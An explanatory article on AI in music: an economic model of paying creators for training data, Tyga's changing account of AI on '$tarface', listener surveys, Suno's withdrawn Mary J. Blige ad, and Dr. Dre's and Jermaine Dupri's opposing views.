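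Paying musicians for training data might not protect their jobs. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents an economic model in which creators receive part of the revenue from AI-generated work, so they can gain from a better AI system even as it takes their customers. In this model, payment shifts more demand to AI and leaves creators better off but consumers worse off. Demand for human work recovers if users have to put in enough effort to get good results from AI.

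Whether the result is good for musicians depends on their contracts. A songwriter who owns her songs could lose sales but gain licence fees, as in the model. A session guitarist who took a single fee and owns no part of the recording could lose bookings and receive nothing in return.

### Tyga, Mary J. Blige and Jermaine Dupri

Tyga's album *$tarface*, released on 31 July 2026, uses AI for instrumental parts that a session player could have performed, while TaTa's first songs use it for parts that a singer could have performed. According to 99JAMZ's *Tyga clarifies AI use on '$tarface' album* (2026), Tyga told TMZ that he wrote all the songs, sang all the vocals, and used AI for the 1980s synthesizers and some guitar solos.

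Tyga's account is hard to rely on because he changed it. Alex Suskind, the news director of *Pitchfork*, said in Interlochen Public Radio's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026) that Tyga had at first firmly denied using AI. Suskind thought musicians could reasonably keep their methods secret, but said Tyga was using that argument to excuse music he had put little effort into. Suskind also said AI was already common in pop and R&B writing sessions, citing Harvey Mason Jr., the head of the Recording Academy, who had seen people use it for everything from drum loops to complete music.

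Listeners are divided over how much AI they will accept in music. In the November 2026 survey of 9,000 people by Deezer and Ipsos, 45 per cent found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master songs, while 54 per cent rejected a full song made with little human involvement. The share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell from 54 to 37 per cent in a year.

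The producer Dr. Dre supports using AI to make beats and compares it with earlier studio technology (Bland, 2026, *Dr. Dre Embraces AI to Create Music, Criticizes Those Who Don’t*). He also said that only people who "have trouble creating" see it as a threat. That ignores musicians who create well but depend on others to hire them.

On 30 August 2026, Suno posted an advertisement in which Mary J. Blige also appeared to support the company, but she had not approved it and Suno soon withdrew it. Suno said it had made the deal with someone who claimed to be her official representative, according to 105.3 The Beat's *Suno Pulls Controversial Ad With Mary J. Blige Amid Backlash* (2026). The footage shows her listening to a demonstration in a studio, and ROMBO Magazine's *Mary J. Blige Appears in a Suno AI Commercial* (2026) quotes her calling the result "pretty dope". But her opinion of the software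 is unknown, because Suno's side had edited her responses and neither she nor her representatives had commented publicly when HOT 97's *Suno Pulls R&B Singer Mary J. Blige's AI Ad After Unauthorized Deal* appeared.

Jermaine Dupri, the Atlanta producer who founded So So Def Recordings, has opposed generated music for years. He predicted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta music icon Jermaine Dupri says generative AI ‘not good’* (2024) that labels would stop signing artists if they could automate everything, and that music would end up made "by nobody but one person". Townsend's work on Solomon Ray comes close to the second prediction. Dupri wanted the industry to unite against AI as it had against Napster, the file-sharing service that record companies forced to close in 2001. But other file-sharing services replaced Napster, and Warner has since become Suno's partner.

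In November 2025, Jermaine Dupri responded to an interview with Telisha Jones, the creator of Xania Monet, by comparing AI singers with Milli Vanilli, the pop duo who lost a Grammy after the public learned that other people had sung on their records. The Source's *Jermaine Dupri Says AI Generated Music Could Lead To ‘Milli Vanilli’ Era* quotes him as asking, "How is this any different than Milli Vanilli?" Unlike Milli Vanilli, who hid their singers, Jones and TaTa's makers openly discussed their use of AI. Another difference is that the duo's records still gave real singers work.

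Dupri also objects to software that does an engineer's job. In September 2026 he rejected a tool marketed as a way to copy one song's mix onto another, called the idea "wack" and told people to stop selling it to younger artists.

Atlanta Black Star (2025) quotes an X user who disagreed with him, arguing that if a person writes the song and makes the beat, having AI perform it is "no different than what you do". Stage Zero described a similar process for TaTa's first songs. In that arrangement, AI replaces the singer but not the producer or the songwriters.
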